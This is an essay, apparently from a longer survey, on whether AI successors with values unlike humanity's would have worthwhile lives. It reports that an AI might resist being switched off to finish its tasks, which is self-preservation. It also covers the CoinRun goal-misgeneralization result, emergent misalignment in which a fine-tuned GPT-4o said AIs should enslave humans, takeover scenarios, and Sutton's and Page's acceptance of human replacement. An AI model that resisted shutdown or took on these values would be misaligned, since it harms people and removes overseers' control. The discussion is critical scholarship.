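The sample is less impressive than its size suggests because it repeats nearly the same design many times. All these people have human reward systems, which selection had already equipped with drives towards affection and company. A commenter asked Pope whether a snake with human intelligence that grew up among humans would be almost completely aligned with them. He said it would probably come to value very different things because it lacked their reward circuitry. His percentages measured how useful each comparison was for predicting AI, and he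 didn't mean that genes account for only 4 percent of human values. An AI also starts without human reward circuitry, though its developers can choose what to reward.

One critic also doubted that ignoring the reward system is a failure, arguing that selection had already accounted for how people would respond to their rewards. On this view, people never had to maximize those rewards, only to behave in ways that spread their genes. A person who turns down the electrode therefore hasn't failed, and the new version of the hopeful argument has no examples of misalignment.

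Another reason AIs may resemble people is that they learn from what people write. A reader's summary of Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* gives this as one of his reasons for optimism. Yudkowsky claims that it would be hard to align an AI even on a simple goal such as duplicating a strawberry. According to the summary, Pope replies that people don't start with such single-minded goals. They acquire many general goals and then apply them to particular tasks, and he thinks AIs should develop the same way. An AI that did so would be less likely to want only one worthless thing. But an AI can learn about human values without adopting them, and some of the values in human writing are vicious.

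### Unintended goals in trained systems

Researchers have produced examples of missed goals in machine learning, so they don't have to rely on evolution or childhood. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for getting the coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned something closer to "go right" than to "get the coin". Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common.

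Nothing of value came of the agent missing its designers' goal. The designers didn't get the coin, and there is no reason to think that running to the right-hand wall was good for the agent. An estimate of how misses usually turn out should include cases like this as well as the human one. A list drawn from machine learning would contain many failed agents and no good lives, but it would also be biased. A small game-playing network wouldn't have had a life worth living even if it had collected every coin, so its failure is little evidence of what a mind capable of such a life would do after missing its target.

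In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues studied a much more capable system, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave it further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. When they then asked the model about unrelated matters, it sometimes declared that AIs should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. About a fifth of its answers to a set of selected questions were misaligned. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security.

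The code was nearly the same in the two cases, so the model must have responded to what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. Further training plausibly strengthened a character willing to harm others, which the model had already learned from human writing. This somewhat supports Pope's view that human text affects how a model goes wrong, since the failure took a form people recognize, but it is not very comforting that the form was a villain. The experiment measured only what the model wrote, so it doesn't show whether the model had lasting goals or any experiences.

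### Values that come from staying alive

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, August 2026) rejects the comparison with evolution for a more basic reason. It argues that the difference between good and bad begins with living things, because they must keep rebuilding themselves or die. Even a single cell has a membrane that lets food in and keeps toxins out. An animal that spits out a bitter berry uses taste as a stand-in for natural selection, which would otherwise remove animals that eat poison. Evolution later added more stand-ins, including fear, attachment and eventually the ability to imagine an action's results before trying it. This account places human values closer to the objective of selection than Soares does.

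AI systems based on language models don't rebuild themselves. If the power failed, the model would stop, and the data centre's staff would have to restore the supply. Heylighen says that such systems have no inherent values, only preferences acquired from human text and users' feedback. Natural selection favoured organisms that competed for food and status, whereas developers and users favour AIs that are useful and pleasing. He therefore doesn't expect AIs to have a hidden wish to dominate people, and worries more about chatbots that flatter unstable users and confirm their delusions.

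On this account, the hopeful argument fails along with the warning. Nothing can be good or bad for a system that has nothing at stake, so there would be no misaligned AI with goals of its own and no valuable AI life.

Heylighen's case against hidden goals is open to doubt. An AI could have a reason to avoid being switched off without inheriting a fear of death, since it can't finish most tasks once it is off. Heylighen replies to arguments of this kind that the real world has too many possible outcomes for any machine to calculate which is best, and he thinks this rules out the scenario in which AIs with almost any goal seek resources and survival. But people can't do that calculation either, and they still work out that money and good health will help them get what they want.

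His argument about feelings has a gap too. Feelings may well have first arisen because they helped fragile bodies survive, but that doesn't show they can't arise in any other way, just as the evolutionary origin of love doesn't show that only evolution could produce it. He is also writing about current systems. An AI successor that ran its own power stations and replaced its own hardware would have to maintain itself, so by his test it might come to have something at stake.

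Heylighen does identify a serious problem with treating an AI's reports of its own feelings as evidence. Language models learn from many human conversations, and training rewards them for replies that people appreciate, so they can imitate a feeling person very well. People are easily convinced. In the 1960s, some users of ELIZA, a program that did little more than turn their statements back into questions, became attached to it and asked to talk to it in private. An AI successor that had learned to talk from human writing would be likely to say its life was full of joy whether or not it felt anything, so its word would be even weaker evidence than a species' approval of itself.

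## From 2023: whose standpoint decides, the designer's or the successor's?

The hopeful argument puts AIs in humanity's place and relies on how humanity turned out. The other main objection to it is that humans would be making the AIs, so they are in natural selection's place and should ask how humanity turned out for selection.

Let *V*(*w*, *s*) be the value of a world *w* by a standard *s*. The hopeful argument starts from the observation that *V*(human world, human values) is high. Replacing "human" with "AI" gives a high *V*(AI world, AI values), which means only that AIs would like the world they had made. People deciding whether to build AIs want to know *V*(AI world, human values). Its counterpart in the human case is *V*(human world, selection's objective).

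The table gives all nine combinations. It assumes that whoever runs a world is competent enough to get roughly what they want.

| World | By selection's "objective" | By human values | By the AIs' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run for gene-spreading | Best | Poor, with art and friendship only where they help genes spread | Poor |
| Run by humans | Mixed: a huge population, but far fewer children than people could have | Best | Poor |
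| Run by misaligned AIs | Worst, if no genes survive | Disputed | Best |

The world arranged to meet each standard ranks highest by that standard. This is close to true by definition, so the AIs' preference for their own world is no evidence of whether humans should want it too.

The real disagreement is about how good the AI world would be by human values, and the analogy can't settle that. Anyone who used it anyway would have to assume that the AI world would do about as well by human values as the human world has done by selection's objective. They would then predict a mixed result, perhaps one that worsens as the AIs gain power, since birth rates fell as people became richer and better at getting what they want.

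### Whether natural selection has a standpoint

Defenders of the hopeful argument can reply that selection has no interests, and therefore no standpoint. People did not harm it by inventing the pill, and a couple who decide against having children do not wrong it.

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, supports this in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), which has a section on "Mother Nature as an Agent". Biologists often use agential thinking, which Veit's *Agential thinking* (2021) defines as modelling something as if it made choices to reach a goal. Wilson's review, also called *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, says Okasha thinks this is often justified for organisms. A cactus doesn't plan anything, but its spines evolved because they kept animals from eating it, so a biologist can usefully treat it as trying to survive. Okasha thinks biologists are more likely to confuse themselves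 when they treat selection as the agent.

His reason, given in Carroll's podcast interview *Samir Okasha on the Philosophy of Agency and Evolution*, is that selection is a blind causal process with no foresight.

Even if selection could have a goal, it would be hard to say what that goal was. Birch's *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha* describes an example from the economist Arthur Robson. Organisms of type A have either 1 or 9 offspring, with equal probability, and organisms of type B have either 1 or 8. An organism that wanted more offspring would choose to be type A. But suppose the weather determines the outcome for all the As together, so that in any generation they all have 9 or all have 1, while each B's outcome is independent. The Bs in a large population then average about 4.5 offspring each in every generation.

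Over ten generations, with five good years and five bad, the As multiply by 9⁵ × 1⁵ = 59,049, and the Bs multiply by 4.5¹⁰, or about 3.4 million. Selection therefore favours type B in the long run. Yet the As have the higher average across all possible runs of weather, 5¹⁰ or about 9.8 million, because a few very lucky runs raise it. "As many copies as possible on average" is therefore the wrong description of selection's objective in this case, since type A does better by that measure. Birch reports Okasha's general view that selection reliably maximizes a quantity only under restrictive assumptions.

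So the table's first column is a standard that people made up to summarize a process. This helps the hopeful argument in one respect, because there was no designer to harm and so nobody need regret humanity's departure from fitness on a designer's behalf. But for the same reason, the human case can't reassure the people who build AIs, or everyone else who has to live with the results. They have bodies, plans and children, and an AI with other goals could take all of these from them.

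Humanity is not a single agent either. Okasha thinks a biological group counts as an agent only when its members have something like a common purpose. An advanced insect colony may qualify, but most groups of animals don't. People disagree about what they want from AI, and a phrase like "human values" hides much of the disagreement. But humanity still differs from selection, because more than 8 billion people each have a standpoint, and an AI could harm any of them.

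### Successors that Soares would welcome

In a 2023 blog post, Nate Soares wrote that he would be delighted if strange artificial or alien minds filled the future and enjoyed themselves in ways he could barely understand. He wanted to correct the impression that he just wants the future to be human, which people can give when they insist on the designer's standpoint.

He distinguishes personal preferences, such as his own for vanilla ice cream over chocolate, from inclusive ones, such as wanting everybody to have ice cream they like and aliens to get whatever satisfies them. He doesn't care whether AIs share his personal preferences, but he wants them to share the inclusive ones. He thinks many of his opponents assume that any intelligent mind will be inclusive. He says that inclusive values are human values too, and an AI could lack them just as easily as it could lack a taste for vanilla.

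In one of the post's parables, spacefaring humans meet the drones of an ant queen. The drones say they would love to kill the humans and lay eggs in their bodies, but they propose trade because the humans are too strong. The humans ask whether sentient beings don't naturally respect one another. The queen is sentient, but the drones say such respect is peculiar to humans.

Soares's other parable reappears, lightly edited, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page of the 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An engineer who values complexity takes comfort in the thought that a powerful AI would have complex values. The AI then becomes superintelligent, burns everything alive on Earth for fuel, and destroys young alien civilizations around other stars. It fills galaxy after galaxy with vaguely human puppets, whose dances satisfy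 drives it acquired in training. The shows are extremely complex, since no two puppets ever say the same thing, but nobody is watching. The AI never had feelings, and it took itself apart long ago to make more shows.

Soares invented these details, and he says he is stating his position in the post rather than defending it. The parable shows that complexity isn't enough to make a future good, but it gives no evidence that a real AI would build anything like this. It also combines two bad things, the murder of living creatures and the building of puppet shows that nobody experiences. If the AI had spared every living creature and built its shows only around lifeless stars, there would be no murders to object to, but the shows would still be worthless to anyone who thinks value requires somebody to experience it.

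Yudkowsky and Soares value tolerance but would reject most of the successors they can imagine. They argue in the supplement that most possible minds don't have cosmopolitan values, and that a powerful mind without them would probably use up the resources that every other civilization in its region needed. They call this "a cosmic paradox of tolerance", because somebody who wants a varied future can't give control of it to a mind that would make everything the same. They would be happy for a wiser civilization to create a few intolerant minds, with safeguards, if those minds added something interesting. They also think it would be dystopian to bind the future to twenty-first-century values forever.

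Like the claim that value is fragile, their argument depends on one AI having nearly all the power. Suppose ten AIs each controlled a tenth of the reachable galaxies and none could take any more. If nine cared only about puppets and one cared about sentient life, a tenth of the galaxies could still have flourishing civilizations. The claim about possible minds is also weaker than it sounds, because developers don't pick minds at random from all the possible ones. Christiano made a version of this point in the comments on Soares's post.

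### Value turnover

Christiano thought Soares had misunderstood his opponents, especially the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Soares took them to believe that AIs would develop cosmopolitan values on their own, but their position as Christiano described it doesn't require this.

On his account, they accept that humans and AIs will probably want different things, and that humans would naturally prefer a future that goes their way. But humans shouldn't make enormous sacrifices to get it, or keep AIs as slaves forever, since they would hate to be treated like that if their positions were reversed. People today have also benefited from value turnover, in which each generation's values replace those of the last. Their ancestors let this happen, perhaps because they had no choice, though they would sometimes have preferred the old values to last. People who are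 glad of those changes should be willing to give AIs some of the same freedom.

Christiano added that the usual talk of paperclips makes this view look sillier than it is, because it suggests that an AI would want something dull and repetitive. If "paperclip" instead stands for some bizarre thing that a creature might come to want after a long process of selection, it is less clear that humans should dismiss it. This argument resembles the golden rule he applied to simulated civilizations in 2018.

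Soares thought this was probably a better summary than he could have written, but he had meant the puppet shows to answer exactly this point about bizarre desires. Christiano replied that the parable gets its force from how silly the AI's values sound and from the AI killing everybody on the way.

Value turnover is in one way a better precedent than natural selection, because our ancestors, unlike natural selection, had a standpoint. A devout farmer from 1500 who could see the world today might be horrified that so many people have stopped praying, while many of his descendants think the change was an improvement.

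The farmer would probably also be overjoyed that nearly all children now live to grow up, so today's world is partly good and partly bad by his values. But that judgment depends on how much he and people today still have in common, and Christiano's podcast interviewer had already pointed out that an AI might be built quite differently.

Critics can also call the argument circular, since people approve of past changes in values using the values those changes produced. Also, values mostly changed as people died of old age and others grew up, without anyone having to be killed. Christiano was not recommending a handover to AI. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, and said a takeover would probably be a mistake even if it didn't.

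Value turnover does give people a reason not to try to fix human values forever, if they are glad their ancestors couldn't. But they can leave the future open without handing it to the first AI that has different values. Sutton also prefers some successors to others. When Christiano asked him, he agreed that it would be better, all else being equal, to hand over to uploads, which are human minds copied into computers.

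### How much kindness would be enough

Christiano mainly objected to the assumption in Soares's parables that a misaligned AI would care so little about people that it would kill them for their atoms. He thought such an AI might well care about people slightly, and that this could be enough to keep them alive.

He measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping any weaker agents that exist get what they want. Humans treat many animals badly, but they care a little about what a cow wants, and he thinks humanity as a whole would spend far more than a millionth of its resources helping weaker creatures get what they want. He understood Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90 percent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth.

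Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that controlled the Sun and gave humans a billionth of its energy could leave them all their daylight. If it gave them a trillionth, they would have about twenty times as much energy as the world economy uses now, but the planet would freeze, and they would have to live in heated shelters or as minds on computers. Christiano thought humans wouldn't have to die at all if the AI's kindness were around a billionth.

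He gave several reasons to expect this much. An AI with a messy collection of preferences has many chances for at least one of them to be kind. Small amounts of kindness take almost no resources, so there would be little pressure in training to remove them. The only intelligent species we know of turned out kinder than this, though nothing directed its evolution toward kindness. AIs learn by imitating humans, and developers reward them for at least seeming kind.

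A sceptic may say that Christiano chose to ask about kindness because humans happen to have it, and that any species might expect its own quirks to be common. He replied that people didn't choose this question because they happen to be kind, since any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI was going to kill them. The objection would apply to a prediction that AIs will enjoy art because humans do.

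Yudkowsky had listed about ten circumstances that helped make humans kind, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people, and concluded that AIs were very unlikely to be kind. Christiano drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Suppose that each of ten circumstances has an even chance of occurring in another species, independently of the rest, and that any one of them produces a little kindness. The chance that none occurs is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 2 if kindness had only one possible source. But the circumstances may not be independent for an AI, because a mind with no body, relatives or equals might lack most of them at once.

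Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution mostly shaped human kindness before humans were very clever, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness often reduced the AI's reward, further training would eventually remove that kindness.

Soares had already addressed a similar hope in *Niceness is unnatural*, where he discusses whether AIs might become nice by growing up among agents who reward cooperation. In his answer to Christiano, he focused on what it means to satisfy a weaker agent's preferences. An AI could grant everybody's wishes and leave only very careful people alive. If it wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Soares thought that humans care about others in one particular way, and that an AI that cared in some other way might leave people ruined or dead.

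He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay five dollars to give all fish what they want, but not if he could spend the money on helping them develop into creatures that understood friendship. If there is always a slightly better use for the money, the fish never get what they wanted. Another reader, who loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, admitted that a perfect future would be no worse without any chickens.

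Christiano thought this made helping others sound much harder than it is. An ordinary person who wanted to help some creatures, he argued, would find out what they thought of the plan, learn that they didn't want to be murdered, and try something else. One commenter added that someone afraid of ruining an alien civilization could leave it alone. Soares moved a little toward Christiano's view. He now thought there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI would warp existing people to suit itself instead of killing them.

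Christiano is more convincing about murder, because anyone who cares at all about what people want should notice, without much philosophy, that they want to live. Soares is more convincing about more ambitious help, since people often disagree about what would be good for them. A commenter also pointed out that an AI with traces of human kindness might have traces of human cruelty, and said he might prefer death to taking that risk. Christiano answered that he was arguing only against the idea that an AI wouldn't care about people either way.

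None of this would make the AI a good successor. If it spent a billionth of its resources on humans, it could spend the rest on other things, and Christiano's argument doesn't establish whether those would be any better than puppet shows.

### Being nice to agents with different values

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) asks how humans should treat AIs whose goals differ from ours. Clippy is his name for the paperclip maximizer. His essay is part of a series responding partly to Hanson, who accuses people worried about AI of treating AIs as hostile outsiders and of wanting too much control over the values of the future. Carlsmith finds some of this criticism unconvincing, but he thinks it points to a real source of discomfort.

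A nice agent, in Carlsmith's sense, gives some weight to what others want just because they want it. If you woke up in a civilization of aliens and were strong enough to kill them all, their wish to live would itself count against doing it. He hopes humans will be agents that aliens would not be afraid to create. Being nice doesn't require adopting everyone else's goals. He thinks a view that gives equal weight to all preferences gives the wrong answer in cases involving sadists, for example.

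Carlsmith separates two fears about misaligned AI. One is that the AIs will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that the AIs' values will shape the long-term future and leave it almost worthless. To consider the second fear alone, he imagines a group of humans who obey the law, treat their neighbours well, and spend their spare money making paperclips. Most people would find them odd, but a liberal society tolerates stamp collectors and fans of noise music, and it would have no good reason to interfere with the paperclip makers either.

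He then supposes that these people are unusually productive and become the most powerful group in the world by honest means. Everyone else keeps their rights and plenty of property, but most of the galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith considers this a catastrophic waste, but very different from a massacre. He compares it to losing a race to settle empty land, and the massacre to an invasion. People may use force against invaders that they may not use against competitors.

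This divides the disputed cell of the table in two. Judged by human values, an AI world could treat the people already alive acceptably but make terrible use of everything else. Human values can also give the AIs' satisfaction some weight. Someone who gave it a tenth of the weight they gave to their own hopes for the future would score a peaceful universe full of contented paperclip makers at 0.1 and a universe that fulfilled those hopes at 1.

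Carlsmith is unsure whether the AIs would have to be sentient to deserve respect. He doubts that present concepts of consciousness are clear enough to base so much moral judgment on, and he imagines aliens who deny humans any moral standing because human brains lack a feature they consider essential. He thinks that if intelligent AIs with different values already live alongside people, they should probably have some say in the future too.

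Carlsmith's case for niceness applies to agents who already exist. An AI has no preferences to respect before it is built, so niceness doesn't oblige humans to create a successor. Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky advised in 2008 against creating AIs of moral importance with different values until humanity was much readier. Carlsmith agrees, but he worries that people will do it anyway and will need a better plan when they do.

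### If value doesn't depend on a standpoint

All these judgements use somebody's values. Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, the table needs another column for the truth about value. "Human lives are valuable" could then be a fact that people have discovered, and the hopeful argument would no longer rest on people's approval of themselves. But this removes the circularity only if people have some way of knowing the truth about value.

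In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street argued that moral realists can't easily explain how people would know moral truths. Natural selection has greatly influenced what humans value. Either this influence had some connection with moral truth or it had none, and she thinks both possibilities are a problem for realists.

If there were no connection, human values would end up near the truth only by an extraordinary coincidence. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda in a boat and letting the wind and tides carry it.

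If there was a connection, the realist presumably has to claim that our ancestors left more descendants because they could recognize moral truths. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. Parents who felt they ought to feed their children fed them, and the children survived to have children of their own. This would have happened whether or not there was any independent truth about what parents ought to do.

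Some realists reply that the match needn't be a coincidence, even if selection never tracked the truth. If survival is usually good, then the creatures that selection favoured for thinking so were right. This would explain the match only to someone who already accepts that survival is good, and people got that belief from the process whose reliability is in question. Other realists say that people can correct their inherited values by reasoning, much as they can do mathematics that was no use to their ancestors. Street would answer that moral reasoning has to start from some values, and that selection influenced those too.

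Suppose, though, that realism is true and that people know roughly what is good. The hopeful argument still needs AIs to live well by that standard. If humans arrived at good values by luck, AIs with a different history would need luck of their own. If reasoning leads to the truth, a very intelligent AI might find it, but it would also have to care. Soares's ant queen might work out that it is wrong to kill humans and want to do it anyway. (Some philosophers think nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without having some motive to avoid it, but the queen's motive might be a weak one.)

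Realism helps the hopeful argument most if pleasure is good in itself. An AI with no interest in morality could then have a good life by enjoying it, even if its values matched no one else's. The argument would still depend on whether the AI felt anything. The argument's defenders would also have to explain how they know that pleasure is good, given that natural selection strongly inclined them to think so.

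Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things. Anyone who agrees has to say whose attitudes they are using when they call a future run by AIs valuable. They can use their own and still value an AI's happiness, as Soares does when he welcomes strange minds that enjoy themselves.

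## 2023 to 2026: from valuable AI lives to accepting replacement

A person can value an AI's happiness without agreeing that the AI should take humanity's place. Soares would welcome strange minds among the stars, but he doesn't want people to build whichever ones they can build first. Some well-known figures in computing are much more willing to see humans replaced, and sometimes cite evolution as a reason.

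### Richard Sutton on succession

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, explained why he expects succession in a 2025 podcast interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*. His argument has four steps:

1. No government or organization speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
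3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AIs or to AI-enhanced people. No step in his argument appeals to natural selection. The argument also doesn't show that the result would be good. An inevitable outcome can be unwelcome, as death from old age has been for most people, and Sutton grants that some outcomes would be worse than others.

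Sutton gives separate reasons for welcoming succession. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so building intelligence would be a great scientific success. He also asks listeners to take the universe's point of view. Humans, animals and plants are replicators, and parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Designers who understood intelligence could change it as they liked, and the AIs they made could design others. Sutton ranks this transition from replication to design with the formation of stars, planets and life.

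Sutton's reasoning almost reverses the analogy with evolution. The hopeful argument depends on AI training resembling natural selection, whereas Sutton celebrates AI because people design it. Today's systems don't fit his description very well, since developers understand little of what gradient descent produces.

Sutton comes closer to an argument from evolution in remarks that *If Anyone Builds It* quotes. He imagines AIs taking over and killing everyone, and asks whether this would be so bad, given that humans succeeded "many predecessors". In the interview, he suggested that we might be like the Neanderthals, giving rise to a new group of people.

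But Neanderthals were mostly a side branch of the human family. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their lands, and left only a small share of their DNA in people today. Inhabitants who die out as newcomers take over suffer a loss that no generation suffers when one species slowly turns into another. If AIs killed everyone, they would repeat what happened to the Neanderthals, and our gradual descent from earlier apes is no reason to welcome that.

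Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, because Nazis were human too, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about giving them power. Sutton said he thinks the present state of the world is pretty bad, which makes him open to change, and that humans shouldn't feel entitled to have things their way because they were here first. But he also said people should want change to be voluntary and not imposed on them, which would rule out a takeover that killed everyone.

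Some of Sutton's arguments are political. In a Singapore lecture reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he called AI development an "unalloyed good" and said that many calls for safety are really calls for centralized control. He thinks AIs, like people, will cooperate if they grow up where cooperation makes sense. Someone could accept this argument for living alongside AIs without wanting to be replaced by them. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) repeats the claim that AI is the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and says people should embrace it with courage and pride.

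### Larry Page and the charge of speciesism

Page, a co-founder of Google, quarrelled with Elon Musk over the same question. *Should The Future Be Human?*, a January 2024 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes a Business Insider report that places the argument at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015. According to a New York Times account quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist". Musk retold the story to the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in 2023. In Spiked's *Like Elon Musk, I’m a speciesist and proud of it* (2023), Musk cheerfully accepts the label and asks what that makes Page.

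The charge of speciesism doesn't depend on evolution. The charge is that preferring one's own species is a prejudice, much like preferring one's own race, and it would apply equally if somebody had written the AI line by line. Page's remark about competition sounds like natural selection, but winning a contest for resources shows only that the winner was suited to the conditions, as Huxley's lichens would be in a colder world.

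According to Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act*, a small group of technology leaders appeal more explicitly to evolution and see digital life as its "natural and desirable" next phase. The piece names Page among those whose comments show this trend. Showing that this phase is natural would not show that it is desirable.

Alexander tests the charge with a story about an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. He asks whether humans should stop them if a microbe or a computer virus could do it, and bets that even Page would side with humanity. He adds that it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

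He thinks the basic rights to life, liberty and property decide such cases. The charge of speciesism may be fair against someone who ignores an AI's suffering because it runs on silicon, but not against people who don't want AIs to kill them, since they would object just as much to a human killer.

### Robin Hanson on descendants

Hanson relies on evolution much more directly. In the Overcoming Bias post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he says evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He counts future AIs as descendants and insists that he means this literally.

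In his account, Darwinian selection can act on anything that tends to cause similar things with the same tendency. Those things count as its descendants, whether or not they share DNA. A novel's descendants can include later novels and the authors it influenced. If you kick a pebble and it knocks others in the same direction, those pebbles are technically your descendants too, though not valuable ones, because they share few of your features and soon stop moving. A computer virus that can alter its own copies might have a longer line of descendants.

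Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from us, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and seem likely to spread in many circumstances. He thinks advanced AIs will do very well by these standards. They are already inheriting nearly everything they can from human culture, and he regards DNA as a temporary way of storing human traits.

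Readers objected that biologists use "descendant" for biological offspring, and that extending the word to AIs gives nobody a reason to care about them. One reader thought AIs would be so unlike us in body and mind that they might as well be alien invaders. Tooby and Cosmides's account of adaptations supports the objectors. Parents inherited a strong attachment to their children, but no general drive to favour whatever resembles them and comes later, so the habit Hanson describes need not extend to AIs.

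Hanson's argument also replaces the evolution analogy instead of supporting it. In the analogy, humans are valuable even though they did not get their values from natural selection, which has none. In Hanson's account, AIs deserve indulgence partly because they take after us. His argument for an AI weakens as its goals get further from human ones, so it helps least with the misaligned AIs that the hopeful argument is about.

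The distinction between rivals and descendants is also hard to apply. AIs that don't exist yet can't be anyone's rivals, but once built they would share the planet with everyone then alive. Since Hanson prefers descendants that do little harm to other descendants, an AI that killed our children would do badly by his own standard.

### Matthew Barnett's three moral views

In 2024 Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, considered what three moral views imply about unaligned AIs. He came to these tentative conclusions:

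| Moral view | What matters | Aligning AI | Delaying AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Welfare, whoever has it | Unclear, perhaps neutral | Unclear, perhaps neutral |
| Concern for the species | That humanity continues | Clearly valuable | Clearly valuable if AI poses more than a negligible risk to humanity |
| Concern for people now alive | How their lives go | Clearly valuable | Probably harmful if the risk of extinction is below about 1 in 3 |

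Total utilitarians often make reducing the risk of extinction their top priority, because so many people could live in the future. Barnett points out that an asteroid that wiped out humanity might leave the universe empty, whereas an AI that did so would probably build a civilization. A utilitarian who considers the two equally bad needs a reason to think the AI civilization would contain little welfare.

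One possible reason is that aligned AIs would share the wish of some humans to create more happy beings. Barnett replies that few humans have this wish. Apart from having children, people mostly create conscious creatures to use them, as when they raise animals for meat. They also like to preserve wild places, even where a utilitarian might prefer data centres full of happy minds. An unaligned AI could be more utilitarian than humans are.

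People who value the species for its own sake might accept delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Barnett rejects this view as speciesist. With 8.2 billion people alive, lowering the risk by that much would save 82 million lives in expectation, while the delay would let billions die of old age. Accepting the delay makes sense only to someone who values humanity's survival beyond the lives of the people alive now.

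AI might bring people now alive great wealth and longer lives, and Barnett uses work by the economist Chad Jones to weigh these benefits against the risk of extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that a present life is worth 6 units, death is worth 0, and AI would make everyone 20 times richer. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, the richer life is worth 6 + ln 20 ≈ 9. Developing AI with an extinction risk of *p* is then worthwhile if 9(1 − *p*) > 6, which holds when *p* is below about a third.

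If extra income loses its value faster as people get richer, less risk is justified. Let welfare be 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is income as a multiple of today's. Welfare is then 6 today and 6.95 for someone 20 times richer, which justifies a risk of about 14 percent. Even infinite wealth wouldn't justify more than 1 in 7. Longer lives can justify larger risks, because twice as many years at today's income would be worth about 12. Barnett's threshold of 1 in 3 therefore depends on assumptions about the value of extra income and about medical progress that many people would question.

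The analogy with evolution matters mainly for total utilitarianism. If misaligned minds can live well, a total utilitarian has to count their lives. Someone who wants humanity to continue won't accept an AI civilization as a substitute, however happy it is. Someone who cares about people now alive wants to know what AI would do to them, and the happiness of AI successors doesn't answer that question.

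Barnett's case doesn't depend on the analogy either. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he argues that future AIs will quite likely be moral patients, and that people shouldn't discriminate against them just because deep learning produced them instead of natural selection. If origins don't matter morally, a resemblance between AI training and natural selection is no reason to value AIs more. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, he claims that the usual argument for delay rests on an implicit preference for the human species. He allows that a utilitarian could still favour delay on other grounds, for example because AIs might lack consciousness or cause immense suffering.

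### Value made on purpose

In his 2024 analysis, Barnett concentrated on value in the ordinary economy, where AIs work and consumers satisfy their preferences. One commenter disagreed with this focus, expecting that an agent deliberately trying to create good lives could produce far more value with the same computing power.

Suppose resources spent on doing good on purpose could produce 1,000 times as much value as resources spent on anything else. A civilization that spent 1 percent of its resources this way would get 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units of value from that 1 percent, and only 0.99 units from everything else. If so, the amount AIs and humans would each spend on doing good on purpose matters far more than whether an AI's factories happen to contain contented workers.

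Another commenter used a toy model to argue that humans would spend more. The model has a million possible sets of values, one of which is yours. Humanity holds 1,000 of them, including yours, and an AI aligned with humanity gives each a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds a random *S* of the million. The probability that these include yours is *S*/1,000,000, and if they do, yours gets a weight of 1/*S*. Its average weight is therefore 1/1,000,000, which makes the aligned AI a thousand times better by your standards.

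Barnett's main answer is that an AI trained on human data wouldn't draw its values at random from everything possible. If it drew them from 10,000 sets that included all the human ones, your values would get an average weight of 1/10,000, and the aligned AI would be only ten times better. He also asked whether the commenter feared future generations of humans, since utilitarianism hardly existed as a tradition 500 years ago and might not last. The commenter did worry about this a little, but expected to share much more with future humans than with an unaligned AI. (The argument from value turnover raises the same issue.)

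Barnett added that happiness counts just as much when someone pursues it selfishly. The first commenter partly agreed, but thought selfish agents would create far fewer happy beings than agents who wanted to create them.

This objection weakens the analogy even for utilitarians. Human lives show that by-products can be valuable, but if most of the value in a large future would come from deliberate effort, one needs to know what the AIs would be trying to do.

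### Harm to people now alive

Humans stopped serving natural selection's objective without anyone having to die, but an AI that replaced humanity might kill people who wanted to live. *If Anyone Builds It* gives this as its first reason for rejecting replacement. Yudkowsky and Soares endorse one day building minds that surpass humanity, but they say that killing everyone who gets in the way of that goal is how a supervillain behaves.

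They also deny that people must choose between their families and the long-term future. They think holding off on building superintelligence protects people alive today and gives humanity time to learn how to create good successors. Someone who would welcome AI successors in a few centuries can still refuse the first ones a company manages to build.

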